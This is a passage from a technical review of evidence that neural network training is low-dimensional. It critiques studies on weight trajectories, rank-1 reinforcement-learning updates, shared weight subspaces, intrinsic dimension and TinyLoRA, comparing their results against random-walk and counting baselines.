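Xu attributes the backbone to the optimizer because weight changes over 200 steps were clearly aligned with it, with cosines of up to about 0.3, while single-batch gradients were not. A random walk would produce the same contrast. PCA computes the backbone from the 200-step changes, so each of them must overlap with it to some extent. In a random walk with 50 checkpoints, the expected cosine starts at 0.2 and falls to zero by the end. A fresh gradient is not part of the data used for PCA, so in a random walk it would be almost perpendicular to the backbone.

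Experiments with other optimizers do not settle the matter either. Under plain SGD, with or without momentum, the first component explained nearly 100% of the variance, and Xu concludes that the richer geometry comes from AdamW's separate scaling of each weight. But weight decay probably explains the straight SGD paths. Assuming the usual starting scale for this type of model, weight decay at the listed settings would by itself have moved the weights by about 40 units without momentum and 55 with it, close to the 40.2 and 54.2 that Xu measured. Both SGD runs also trained poorly, reaching losses of 8.1 and 5.1, against 1.6 for AdamW.

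A more gradual test changed β₂, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects AdamW's updates. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.80 reduced the first component's share, measured on rescaled displacements, from 69% to 64%. So the optimizer seems to affect the path, but in these runs the share went from the null value to slightly below it.

Comparing different periods of training gives stronger evidence that the path is not a pure random walk. Xu computed one main direction for the first 4,000 steps and another for the remaining 6,000, measured from step 4,000. The absolute cosine between them was 0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees, whereas in a random walk they would be nearly perpendicular. The 200-step changes also reversed direction along the backbone around step 5,000, shortly after Xu doubled the weight of the memory task in the loss. The network apparently moved along a preferred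 direction early in training and later moved partway back.

### Two meanings of "rank 1" in reinforcement learning

The strongest claims of low dimension are about language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, October 2025) reported that a rank-1 update recovers nearly all of the improvement in reasoning.

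The rank of a weight update describes a single matrix at a single moment. Subtracting the matrix before training from the matrix after it gives the difference ΔW, which singular value decomposition writes as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each the product of a column and a row. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, but the term with the largest singular value has only about 8,000 free numbers. Adding just that term to each matrix of the original model recovered an average of 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance. Models that were instead trained on example answers needed many more terms.

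Cai and colleagues scale the first term up to the length of the whole of ΔW before testing it, so this result does not mean that 99% of the change has rank 1. If the term made up 10% of the squared length, for example, they would multiply it by about 3.2. Several of the other large terms also improved reasoning substantially when tested alone.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank 1" to describe the path instead. For each matrix, they flatten the change at every checkpoint into a row, stack the rows, and keep the first singular component. Rank 1 here means that the matrix moves along a straight line from its starting point. A matrix can move in a straight line towards a change of full rank, or follow a curved path on which every change has rank 1, so neither property implies the other.

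### Do the weights move in a straight line?

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models for 500 steps and found that, for most matrices, the coordinate along the first principal component grew almost linearly, with an R² above 0.98. They used uncentred PCA, under which a random walk's first coordinate follows a quarter of a sine wave, which is also close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.96. In the one matrix whose variance shares they report, the first component accounted for 81% of the variance in the first five components, compared with 84% for a random walk.

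The fit by Cai and colleagues has a similar weakness. They describe the rank-1 term as evolving linearly during training, but they regress the model's accuracy on the vector u₁ from each checkpoint. If accuracy rose steadily, the same regression on the positions of a random walk would have an R² of about 0.99. The random walk is not an exact null model, because u₁ is a direction and not a position, but the comparison suggests that a high R² is easy to obtain.

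Fitting a line to each weight separately is a much better test, because it doesn't rely on PCA, which selects the direction that changes most smoothly. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found R² values concentrated near 0.8 for reinforcement learning, compared with an average of about 0.44 for a single coordinate of a random walk. When they trained the same model on example answers instead, the values centred on about 0.4, as we would expect without drift. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to push the weights steadily in one direction.

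The result held for models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and for several training algorithms. It also held when Wang and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain SGD, so the optimizer's scaling is not the cause here. They propose that the reward is too noisy for a model to learn rare patterns, so training steadily pushes it towards the most common successful ones. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the gradient stays close to the average gradient of successful answers at the start of training, as long as the weights remain near their starting values. Adding artificial noise to training on example answers raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, which supports the role of noise, although adding even more lowered it again.

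### What does extrapolation achieve?

The past steps of a random walk don't help predict its next one, so successful prediction is the clearest evidence of drift. Cai and colleagues' method, AlphaRL, predicts the final rank-1 terms from early checkpoints. Wei and colleagues' method, RELEX, fits a straight line to the first component's coordinate and extends it.

| Method and model | Share of training used | Accuracy after extrapolation | Accuracy after full training |
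|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaRL, Qwen3-8B trained with DAPO | 40% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| AlphaRL, Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO | 40% | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| AlphaRL, Qwen3-8B trained with RLOO | 40% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| RELEX, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| RELEX, Qwen3-4B | 15% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| RELEX, Qwen3-8B | 20% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

DAPO, GRPO and RLOO are reinforcement-learning algorithms. The AlphaRL figures are averages over six reasoning tests. The RELEX figures are for MATH, a set of competition problems, after training with GRPO.

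AlphaRL needs a target accuracy. Cai and colleagues use the fully trained model's accuracy, which a developer hoping to skip the rest of training would not know. RELEX does not need a target, but much of its improvement comes early. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 48.2% before training. From the first 75 steps, RELEX predicted weights for step 100 that scored 67.8%. Extending the prediction to step 500 added only about 4 of the 23 points gained in total. For Qwen3-4B, the same extension added 6 of 22 points.

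Those extra points are still hard to explain without drift, but extrapolating along the straight line eventually fails. With 50 steps of data, the predicted Qwen3-8B weights scored 84.7% at step 500 but 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the untrained model's 73.9%. More data did not always help. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy at step 1,000 fell from 78.3% to 50.9% when RELEX used 125 steps of data instead of 50. Wei and colleagues conclude that users have to find the right number of steps by testing each model.

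Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they extended the line from the starting weights through those at step 300. Accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked when they extrapolated to about step 900, then fell. They therefore alternated real training with extrapolation to correct the direction regularly. With 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model needed 180 real steps to reach an accuracy that took 1,100 steps of ordinary training. With 100 of each, it reached a higher accuracy but reduced the number of real steps by a factor of only 1.6.

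## Do different networks share a low-dimensional space?

Each trajectory in the last section came from a single network. Comparing the weights of different networks is harder. Networks with different architectures have different numbers of weights, so their weight vectors do not belong to the same space. Even two networks with the same architecture can compute identical functions with very different weights, for example if their hidden units are in a different order. Comparing predictions avoids both problems, and there is good evidence that many kinds of networks make similar predictions during training. The evidence that they also share a low-dimensional subspace of weights is much weaker.

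### Prediction space

In prediction space, a point represents each network by its class probabilities on a fixed list of inputs. With N inputs and C classes, the point has N(C − 1) free coordinates, because the probabilities for each input add up to 1. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this is 450,000. Every such space includes the point "ignorance", where all classes have the same probability for each input, and the point "truth", where the correct class has a probability of 1.

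Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, measured how far apart two networks are with the Bhattacharyya distance. If the networks give class c the probabilities p(c) and q(c) for some input, the distance for that input is

−ln Σ √(p(c) q(c)), summing over the classes

The distance between two networks is the average of the distances between their predictions on each of the N inputs. It is zero if their predictions are identical. A network's distance from truth, which gives every correct label probability 1, is half its cross-entropy loss. With ten classes, the distance between truth and ignorance, which gives every class equal probability, is ½ ln 10, or about 1.15.

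Averaging the logarithms keeps the distance between similar networks small even when N is large. Suppose the sum inside the logarithm is 0.99 for each of 50,000 inputs, so the two networks almost agree. The more familiar Hellinger distance multiplies these sums together, and 0.99 to the power of 50,000 is practically zero, so that distance would be near its maximum. The Bhattacharyya distance is about 0.01.

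### Coordinates with negative squared length

Mao and colleagues used intensive principal component analysis (InPCA) to find the main directions in a set of networks. InPCA takes the matrix of distances between all pairs of networks, subtracts the row and column averages, multiplies by −½, and finds the eigenvectors. If the entries were squared Euclidean distances, this would give the same coordinates as ordinary PCA. Bhattacharyya distances do not always match the squared Euclidean distances between a set of points, so some eigenvalues can be negative.

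Suppose three networks classify the same input into one of two classes. A gives the first class a probability of 0.99, B gives it 0.5 and C gives it 0.01. The distance from A to C is 1.614, and B is 0.256 from each of them. If these distances are treated as squared lengths, the sides are 1.27, 0.51 and 0.51, which cannot form a triangle because the two short sides together are shorter than the long one. InPCA puts A and C at −0.635 and 0.635 on one axis, with B at zero. It then separates B from the other two by 0.384 on a second axis, where squared differences are subtracted instead of added. The squared distance from A to B is then 0.635² − 0.384² = 0.256, which matches the original distance.

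InPCA reproduces every distance exactly if it keeps all the coordinates, but its plots can be misleading. In the CIFAR-10 results, the second-largest eigenvalue by magnitude was negative, so some networks that look far apart in a plot make nearly the same predictions.

### What 2,296 networks have in common

Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture (fully connected, several convolutional types and a vision transformer), the size, the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and the random starting weights. They saved each network at about 70 points in training, which gave 151,407 models. A smaller experiment on ImageNet gave 792 models.

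| Predictions on | Dimensions of prediction space | Explained stress, top 3 | Explained stress, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 50,000 ImageNet training images | 49,950,000 | 84% | 96% |

Explained stress is similar to explained variance but uses the squares of the eigenvalues:

1 − √(Σ λₖ² over the dropped dimensions / Σ λₖ² over all dimensions)

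Squaring almost eliminates the contribution of variation that is spread thinly over many directions. Suppose 2,296 paths in ordinary space share a start and an end, and each bends away from the straight line between them in a smooth arc, in its own direction, by as much as the distance from start to end. The straight line then holds only 14% of the variance, but its explained stress is 88%. Networks that fit their training data also start near ignorance and end near truth, so a high explained stress in three dimensions could come largely from the shared endpoints. Mao and colleagues also report the share of the pairwise distances that the coordinates reproduce, which does not have this problem. With ten dimensions, it was 56% for the test images.

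Other results show more convincingly that the paths themselves are alike. Mao and colleagues found that the most direct path from ignorance to truth was far from all the trajectories. If each network bent in its own direction, this path would run between them, so the networks must bend away from it in similar directions. They suggest this happens because networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late, whereas on the direct path the predictions for every image improve at the same rate. They also built a three-dimensional space from four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of models about 20% and 80% of the way there. After they left out the models farthest from truth, this space reproduced the pairwise distances about as well as the first eight InPCA dimensions.

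Architecture had the largest effect on the path a network took. When Mao and colleagues grouped the trajectories by distance, the groups mainly matched architectures, with convolutional networks separate from fully connected networks and transformers. On test images, networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes. The optimizer had the next largest effect, mainly in convolutional networks, where runs with Adam resembled one another more than runs with SGD did. Learning rate and weight decay made little difference. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but got farther along it with the same number of updates. About 55% of the models that lay far from the common path were trained with Adam.

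Networks that start from different points can still share a low-dimensional space, so a common starting point does not fully explain it. Mao and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a random "teacher" network on artificial data. The top ten dimensions had an explained stress of 87% when training began near ignorance, and 85% when it began from ten different points. The result hardly depended on whether the data had a few dominant directions or varied equally in all of them. But all the networks were learning the same labels, and training them on different labels would show how much the shared labels contribute.

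Pretrained models also change their outputs in partly similar ways when they learn the same task. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) took six models that match images to text, fine-tuned them on eight tasks, and measured how each model's image-to-text similarities shifted. The average cosine similarity between shifts was 0.47 for different models on the same task and 0.23 for the same model on different tasks.

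None of this implies that the weights share a subspace. Mao and colleagues found that a few principal components could not explain the weights of networks that differed only in their random initialization. The share explained by the top components was inversely proportional to the number of initializations, as it would be if each run moved in a different direction.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

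Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make a much stronger claim about weights. They propose that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their training data and starting weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including about 500 vision transformers, 50 versions of the 8-billion-weight LLaMA-3 and 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. These adapters, called LoRAs, leave the model's original weights fixed and add to each chosen weight matrix a product BA of two thin matrices, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows.

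For each layer, the method pools the rows (or columns) of that layer's weight matrices from all the models, subtracts their average, and applies PCA. For the Mistral adapters, Kaushik and colleagues report that most of the information lay in 16 or fewer directions in every layer.

They then projected the weights of models not used in the PCA onto the subspace and tested how well the projected models worked.

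| Unseen models | Original score | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Mistral adapters, subspace from 50 others | 73.7 | 55.8 |
| The same adapters, subspace from 250 others | 73.7 | 71.9 |
| The same adapters, subspace from 450 others | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Five vision transformers, 16 directions | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch, 80% of variance kept | 81.0% | 77.9% |

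The adapter scores measure how much the generated text overlaps with a reference answer. The other scores are classification accuracies.

### Is the low dimension a matter of counting?

The counting limit from the last section also applies to whole models. Fifty LLaMA models, each flattened into a vector, would span at most 49 directions after centring, even if they had nothing in common.

This limit does not explain the Mistral result, because pooling the adapters' rows gives many more data points than there are models. The 500 adapters supply 8,000 rows, each with 4,096 coordinates in a layer that takes the model's main activations as input. If these rows pointed in random directions, the top 16 components would hold only about 1% of the variance, so the observed concentration is not due to chance.

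Pooling also means that the 16 directions describe individual rows, each with its own 16 coefficients. One adapter's A matrix still needs 16 × 16 = 256 coefficients, and a 768 × 768 matrix from a vision transformer needs 12,288 if only its rows are compressed. So the models do not lie in a 16-dimensional subspace of weight space.

### A shared starting point

The models may be similar because most of them began as copies of one another. In a Hacker News thread, *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), the commenter modeless objected that the similarity of the "500 Vision Transformers" is unsurprising because they are fine-tuned versions of one base model. The list of models supports this. Many have names beginning with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a standard pretrained checkpoint, and some seem to differ only in one setting, such as the dropout rate. More than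 half of the listed GPT-2 models come from one user's series.

Fine-tuning usually changes weights very little. *CERSA* (2026) compared the main directions of a large vision transformer's weight matrices before and after fine-tuning on eight image datasets, and found them more than 99.5% similar every time. Suppose the base weights have length 100 and each model adds an update of length 5, perpendicular to the base and to the other models' updates. The base then makes up 99.75% of each model's squared length, even though the updates have no direction in common.

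Kaushik and colleagues' published algorithm leaves most of the base matrix in the data because it subtracts only one average per coordinate, taken over all the pooled rows. They acknowledge that this differs from the setting of their theory, in which subtracting the average model cancels the common starting weights. Their convergence theorem gives conditions under which a shared subspace can be estimated, but they state that it does not prove that a low-rank shared subspace exists.

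Testing unseen models is not enough to show that different networks share a subspace if those models come from the same base. A simple control would keep each vision transformer's own first and last layers and use the base model's weights for everything in between. If accuracy stayed near 87.8%, the shared subspace would have added little to accuracy.

Networks also keep traces of a common origin after fine-tuning. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses these traces to identify which base model a fine-tuned language model came from, by comparing the spectra of their weights. This would be difficult if all networks with the same architecture converged to the same weights regardless of where they started.

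### What the adapters add

The Mistral adapters are better evidence because they contain only the changes to the base model. The score rose from 55.8 to 71.9 as the number of adapters grew from 50 to 250, which shows that adapters for other tasks contain useful information about a new task. It also suggests that 50 tasks do not cover many of the directions needed for a new one. The comparison omits the score of Mistral with no adapter, so we cannot tell how much of the 72.3 is due to the projected adapter.

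As a control, Kaushik and colleagues kept the leftover components instead of the leading ones, and performance dropped sharply. This is a weak test, since the leftover components account for less of the weights by construction.

A shared base model could still produce similar adapters. The gradient for each row of A is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, which come largely from the same frozen model. If these inputs vary mostly in a few directions, adapters for unrelated tasks will tend to change A in those directions. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found something similar when it trained one base model with several methods: all but one produced updates that read from nearly the same input directions. The exception was direct preference optimization, whose update was orthogonal to that of supervised fine-tuning, so starting from the same model does not guarantee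 that updates share a subspace.

How much networks share also depends on the task. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) subtracted the pretrained weights from those of fine-tuned image models and divided the differences into shared and task-specific parts. The shared part was larger than the task-specific part for the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, but more was task-specific in models trained on three larger, more varied datasets.

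The adapter analysis also has a technical problem. Multiplying B by any invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged but can change the principal components of A and B. Kaushik and colleagues note this and say that analysing BA itself would avoid the problem.

### Networks trained from scratch

Testing whether the subspace is universal requires networks with independent starting weights. Kaushik and colleagues used nine ResNet-50 classifiers trained on different datasets, and the networks kept most of their accuracy after projection onto the subspace. But each data point in their analysis was a single convolution kernel, the small grid of weights that connects one channel to another. Of the 52 convolutions they compared, 36 have 1 × 1 kernels, each a single number that one component reproduces exactly. The other 16 have 3 × 3 kernels, with nine numbers each.

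It would take eight components to explain 80% of the variance in nine independent, equally variable numbers, but the reported number of coefficients suggests that one or two were enough. Trained kernels evidently have similar shapes in different networks. We can infer little from this about the hundreds of channels that the kernels connect, where most of a network's degrees of freedom are.

Kaushik and colleagues came closer to testing those connections by analysing the whole weight matrices of twenty small networks that generate 3D shapes. But for the reconstructions they reported, they fitted the subspace to all twenty networks, including the one being reconstructed, and kept 95% of the variance. Even so, reconstruction raised the average error against the true shape from 0.051 to 0.087.

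*Position* (2026), which argues for generating network weights directly with AI, treats the hypothesis favorably but calls the evidence "still preliminary". A stricter test could borrow from *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which studies activations. That paper estimated a subspace from each half of its data, checked that the two agreed, and then compared angles between subspaces with those for random subspaces of the same dimension. For weights, each half would need networks with different random starts, and researchers would have to match the hidden units before comparing the networks. Without this matching, two networks that differ only in the order of their units would count as evidence against a shared subspace.

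## How many trainable parameters does a task need?

Another way to look for a low dimension is to restrict training in advance and see whether the network still learns. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) trained networks inside random subspaces of their weight space, which gives the subspace training dimension defined in the first section. Published counts of this kind range from 4 to over 500,000 and depend on the starting weights, the choice of subspace, the training signal and the definition of success, as well as the task.

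### Training in a random subspace

In the first section's formula, θ = θ₀ + Pz, Li and colleagues used an ordinary random initialization for θ₀ and gave each column of P length 1. The d trainable numbers in z start at zero. If g is the gradient for the full set of weights, the gradient for z is Pᵀg, so a step of SGD moves the weights by

Δθ = −η P Pᵀ g

The columns of P are nearly perpendicular when D is large, so this update is roughly the ordinary step projected onto the subspace. Every weight can still change, but only in combinations of d fixed patterns.

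Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of a fully trained one. When they required 100%, the required d varied widely. It could be nearly as high as D if the full network was very well tuned, or much lower if the restriction reduced overfitting.

| Task | Network | Weights | Dimension for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
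| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet photographs | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
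| Atari Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The intrinsic dimension hardly depended on size among fully connected networks. Across 20 such networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Extra weights therefore mostly added dimensions to the set of solutions. The dimension does depend on the type of network, however. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way did not change the dimension for the fully connected network, but raised it almost fivefold for the convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels.

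Simple targets can need very few dimensions. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks to solve differential equations instead of fitting data. On a one-dimensional problem, training along ten random directions matched the final loss from training all 480 of the network's weights. For a twisted elastic disk, about 50 directions came close to the final loss from training all 775 weights.

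The image results are less impressive than they look because the accuracy thresholds are low, about 90% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also trained 1,000 very small networks in the ordinary way to see whether they could do as well with as few weights. The fully connected networks generally needed more weights than the subspace had dimensions, but some convolutional networks nearly matched it.

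### When does a random subspace contain a solution?

If the solutions form a flat set, the number of trainable parameters needed equals the number of constraints the solutions satisfy, as in the first section's example with three linear equations. Real low-loss sets are curved and limited in extent, so Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, considered how the set looks from the starting point of training.

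Let S be the set of all weights with loss at most ε. Draw a sphere of radius 1 around the starting weights and mark every direction that leads to a point of S. A subspace through the start meets S only if it contains one of the marked directions. To measure the size of the marked set A, draw a vector g of independent standard normal numbers, find how far A extends along g, and average over many draws:

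w(A) = ½ E[max g · (x − y)], over all x and y in A

This is the Gaussian width, and its square behaves like a dimension. If the marked directions fill an s-dimensional subspace, w² is about s. By a result known as Gordon's escape theorem, a random d-dimensional subspace almost certainly misses S when d + w² is clearly below D. If the marked set is convex on the sphere, the subspace almost certainly hits S when d + w² is clearly above D, so the threshold is

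d* = D − w²

A network's low-loss set may not be convex in this sense, and even when the subspace contains a solution, the optimizer still has to find it. But the formula roughly indicates how large these sets must be. If a 750-dimensional subspace is just enough for a network with 199,210 weights, w² is about 198,460.

Larsen and colleagues worked out the case of a simple bowl, with loss ½ Σ λᵢwᵢ² and a starting point at distance R from the minimum. Their approximate upper bound on the threshold is

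Σ R² / (R² + 2ε/λᵢ)

Each steep direction adds nearly 1 to the sum, and each flat direction adds almost nothing. For example, suppose ten directions have curvature 1 and 990 have curvature 10⁻⁸. If training starts 10 units from the minimum and the target loss is 0.005, the bound is 10.1. Either lowering the target to 0.00005 or starting 100 units away raises the bound to 19.8, although the curvatures are the same.

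The same pattern appeared in three convolutional networks. The chance of reaching a target accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of dimensions, and higher targets required more dimensions. Taking just 4 to 16 ordinary training steps before restricting training to a subspace reduced the number of dimensions needed for high accuracies, presumably because the starting point was closer to the low-loss set.

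### Choosing the subspace

Larsen and colleagues reduced the dimension much further by using a full training run to choose the subspace. They applied PCA to the run's weight trajectory, kept the leading components, and trained again from the start within them. Between 20 and 60 dimensions were enough to reach full accuracy.

This count leaves out the resources needed to find the subspace. A random subspace can be regenerated from a single seed, whereas 50 principal components of a training run take 13.6 million numbers to store for a network with 272,500 weights. The subspace they span also passes close to the first run's final weights, as it would for a random walk, so the second run has a known solution nearby.

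In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) chose directions by their effect on training. For a network with 4,810 weights that classifies small images of digits, they calculated how a tiny change in each starting weight would change each final weight. The singular values of the resulting matrix, the training Jacobian, show how much training magnifies or shrinks a small change along each of 4,810 directions.

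About 3,000 of the singular values were very close to 1, so training left changes along those directions almost untouched. Such changes had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images, but they did affect those for white noise. Belrose and Scherlis call these directions the bulk, which is different from the bulk subspace of the Hessian covered in the next section.

They then trained the network within different sets of these directions:

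| Directions available | Number needed for effective training |
|---|---|
| Those that training shrinks most | About 300 |
| Those that training magnifies most | About 1,000 |
| Those that training changes least | About 4,000 |

The last figure is larger than the number of directions with singular values near 1, which training normally leaves nearly unchanged. Training therefore succeeded only once the subspace also included many directions that it normally changes. All the runs used the same number of epochs, so longer training might reduce the figures. The subspace again comes from an earlier training run, but the unchanged directions overlapped strongly between different random starts, and even between real and shuffled labels. They depend mainly on the input images and largely disappeared when Belrose and Scherlis trained on white noise.

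### Starting from a pretrained model

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) replaced the random θ₀ with the weights of a pretrained language model. RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, so storing a dense P with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes. They instead used a structured random matrix that they could apply without storing it in full. They also used some of the d trainable numbers to scale the update separately in each layer, which usually lowered the intrinsic dimension.

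| Model | MRPC, 3,700 sentence pairs | QQP, 363,000 question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

In both tasks, the model decides whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. The table gives the number of trainable parameters needed to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this number as the length of the task's description, given the pretrained model. Someone who already has RoBERTa-Large needs only a random seed and 207 numbers, less than a kilobyte, to reconstruct the MRPC classifier.

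"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" tests whether pretraining lowers a task's intrinsic dimension by training RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measuring the dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension of all six fell throughout pretraining, even though pretraining didn't include those tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower dimensions, but that comparison used existing models with different pretraining methods and data, so it is weaker evidence about size than the checkpoints are about pretraining.

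Pretraining also makes the 90% threshold harder to interpret. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy on a two-way task and guessing gets 50%, the threshold is 81%, which is only 31 of the 40 points between guessing and full fine-tuning. A model that is already good at the task may pass the threshold before any fine-tuning, which would make its subspace training dimension zero.

### TinyLoRA

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower counts for language models. Its method, TinyLoRA, is a much smaller version of the LoRA adapters described in the last section. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The rank-1 reinforcement-learning updates in the section on trajectories also had thousands of free parameters per matrix.

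TinyLoRA starts from the singular value decomposition of each pretrained matrix W and keeps only its r largest singular values, in the diagonal matrix Σ, with the matching directions in U and V. The new matrix is

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + ... + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

Each Pᵢ is a fixed random r × r matrix, and training changes only the u numbers v₁, ..., vᵤ. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments. With u = 1, each weight matrix has a single trainable number, which sets the strength and sign of a fixed update. Sharing that number across several weight matrices reduces the total further.

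Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in total. Dividing 196 by 16 and rounding up gives 13, so each of the 13 numbers probably controls up to 16 matrices. Almost all of the model's billions of weights can still change, but only in 13 fixed patterns.

Morris and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of this model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million. For each parameter count, they tried seven learning rates and reported the best result, averaged over three random seeds.

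They also trained three Qwen2.5 models on harder problems and averaged the results over six mathematics tests, including GSM8K.

| Model | Numbers trained | Before | After | Full training | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7% | 37.1% | 48.0% | 29% |
| 3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7% | 45.0% | 48.0% | 80% |
| 7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3% | 50.1% | 55.2% | 66% |
| 7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 87% |
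| 7B-Math | 196 | 37.2% | 43.7% | 59.5% | 29% |
| 7B-Math | 392 | 37.2% | 52.8% | 59.5% | 70% |

The larger instruction-tuned model gained more with fewer trainable parameters, and Morris and colleagues saw the same trend across the Qwen2.5 family. They suggest that models with a trillion weights may need only a handful of trainable parameters for many tasks. But models of the same size can also differ. With 196 trainable parameters, the 7B-Instruct model achieved 87% of the full gain, while the 7B-Math model achieved only 29%.

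The number of parameters needed also depends on the model family. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved on GSM8K, while Qwen gained about 5 points with just one.

### What do the 13 parameters count?

The size of the headline gain is uncertain. In the experiments on harder problems, the same 7B-Instruct model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%. It reaches 91.8% with 13 numbers and 91.7% with full training. Training 13 numbers therefore adds about 15 points in one comparison and fewer than 4 in the other. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% from an earlier paper and do not explain the difference. They also call the model Qwen2.5-7B in some places and Qwen3-8B in another.

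Different prompts or rules for extracting the answer could explain the difference between the two baselines. If so, much of the 15-point gain may come from learning to format answers as expected. With the higher baseline, the untrained model exceeds 90% of the fully trained accuracy, so GSM8K needs no trainable parameters by Li and colleagues' criterion.

The 13 numbers also cannot contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues stored them in 16 bits each, or 208 bits altogether, far too few to hold the answers to 7,500 problems. Almost everything the model needs to solve them must already be in the pretrained weights, which also supply the directions U and V. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already there and that training changes only the style, for instance by making the answers longer. A useful control would train 13 numbers with a reward for format or length alone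 to see how much of the gain remains.

Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may also have seen similar problems during pretraining, which could explain its unusually strong results. An update that makes a model recall familiar solutions could be just as small as one that improves its reasoning. They tested only mathematics, so it is unclear whether such small updates would work in subjects the model knows less about.

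The number of trainable parameters a task needs depends on the training signal, as the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning shows. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every detail of the written solutions, including irrelevant wording, which uses up the update's small capacity. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so irrelevant variation averages out over many attempts.

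However, the two methods also trained on different solutions. Supervised fine-tuning used solutions from the dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) provides evidence that this difference matters. In its experiment, a TinyLoRA student trained on its own attempts but received feedback on every token from a teacher. The teacher was the same base model, fine-tuned with far more trainable parameters. On mathematics problems, the student's rewards were about 10% higher than with direct reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. Detailed feedback can therefore work with small updates, at least with the 3,984 parameters trained in this experiment, and training on the model's own attempts may matter most.

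### From short descriptions to generalization bounds

If an update is small, we can also bound how much better the model does on its training examples than on new ones. We can describe at most 2ᶜ updates in exactly C bits, so if C is small compared with the number of training examples, it is unlikely that any of these updates produces a large gap. Aghajanyan and colleagues used this reasoning to bound the gap by a multiple of √(d/m), where d is the number of trained parameters and m is the number of training examples. The bound does not depend on the size of the pretrained model, but it applies only to models trained inside the subspace.

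In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues extended the argument to reinforcement learning. A language model's answers are partly random, so they treated the randomness as a separate input drawn in advance, which makes each answer a fixed function of the problem, the random input and the update. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on new problems is at least the accuracy on the training problems minus

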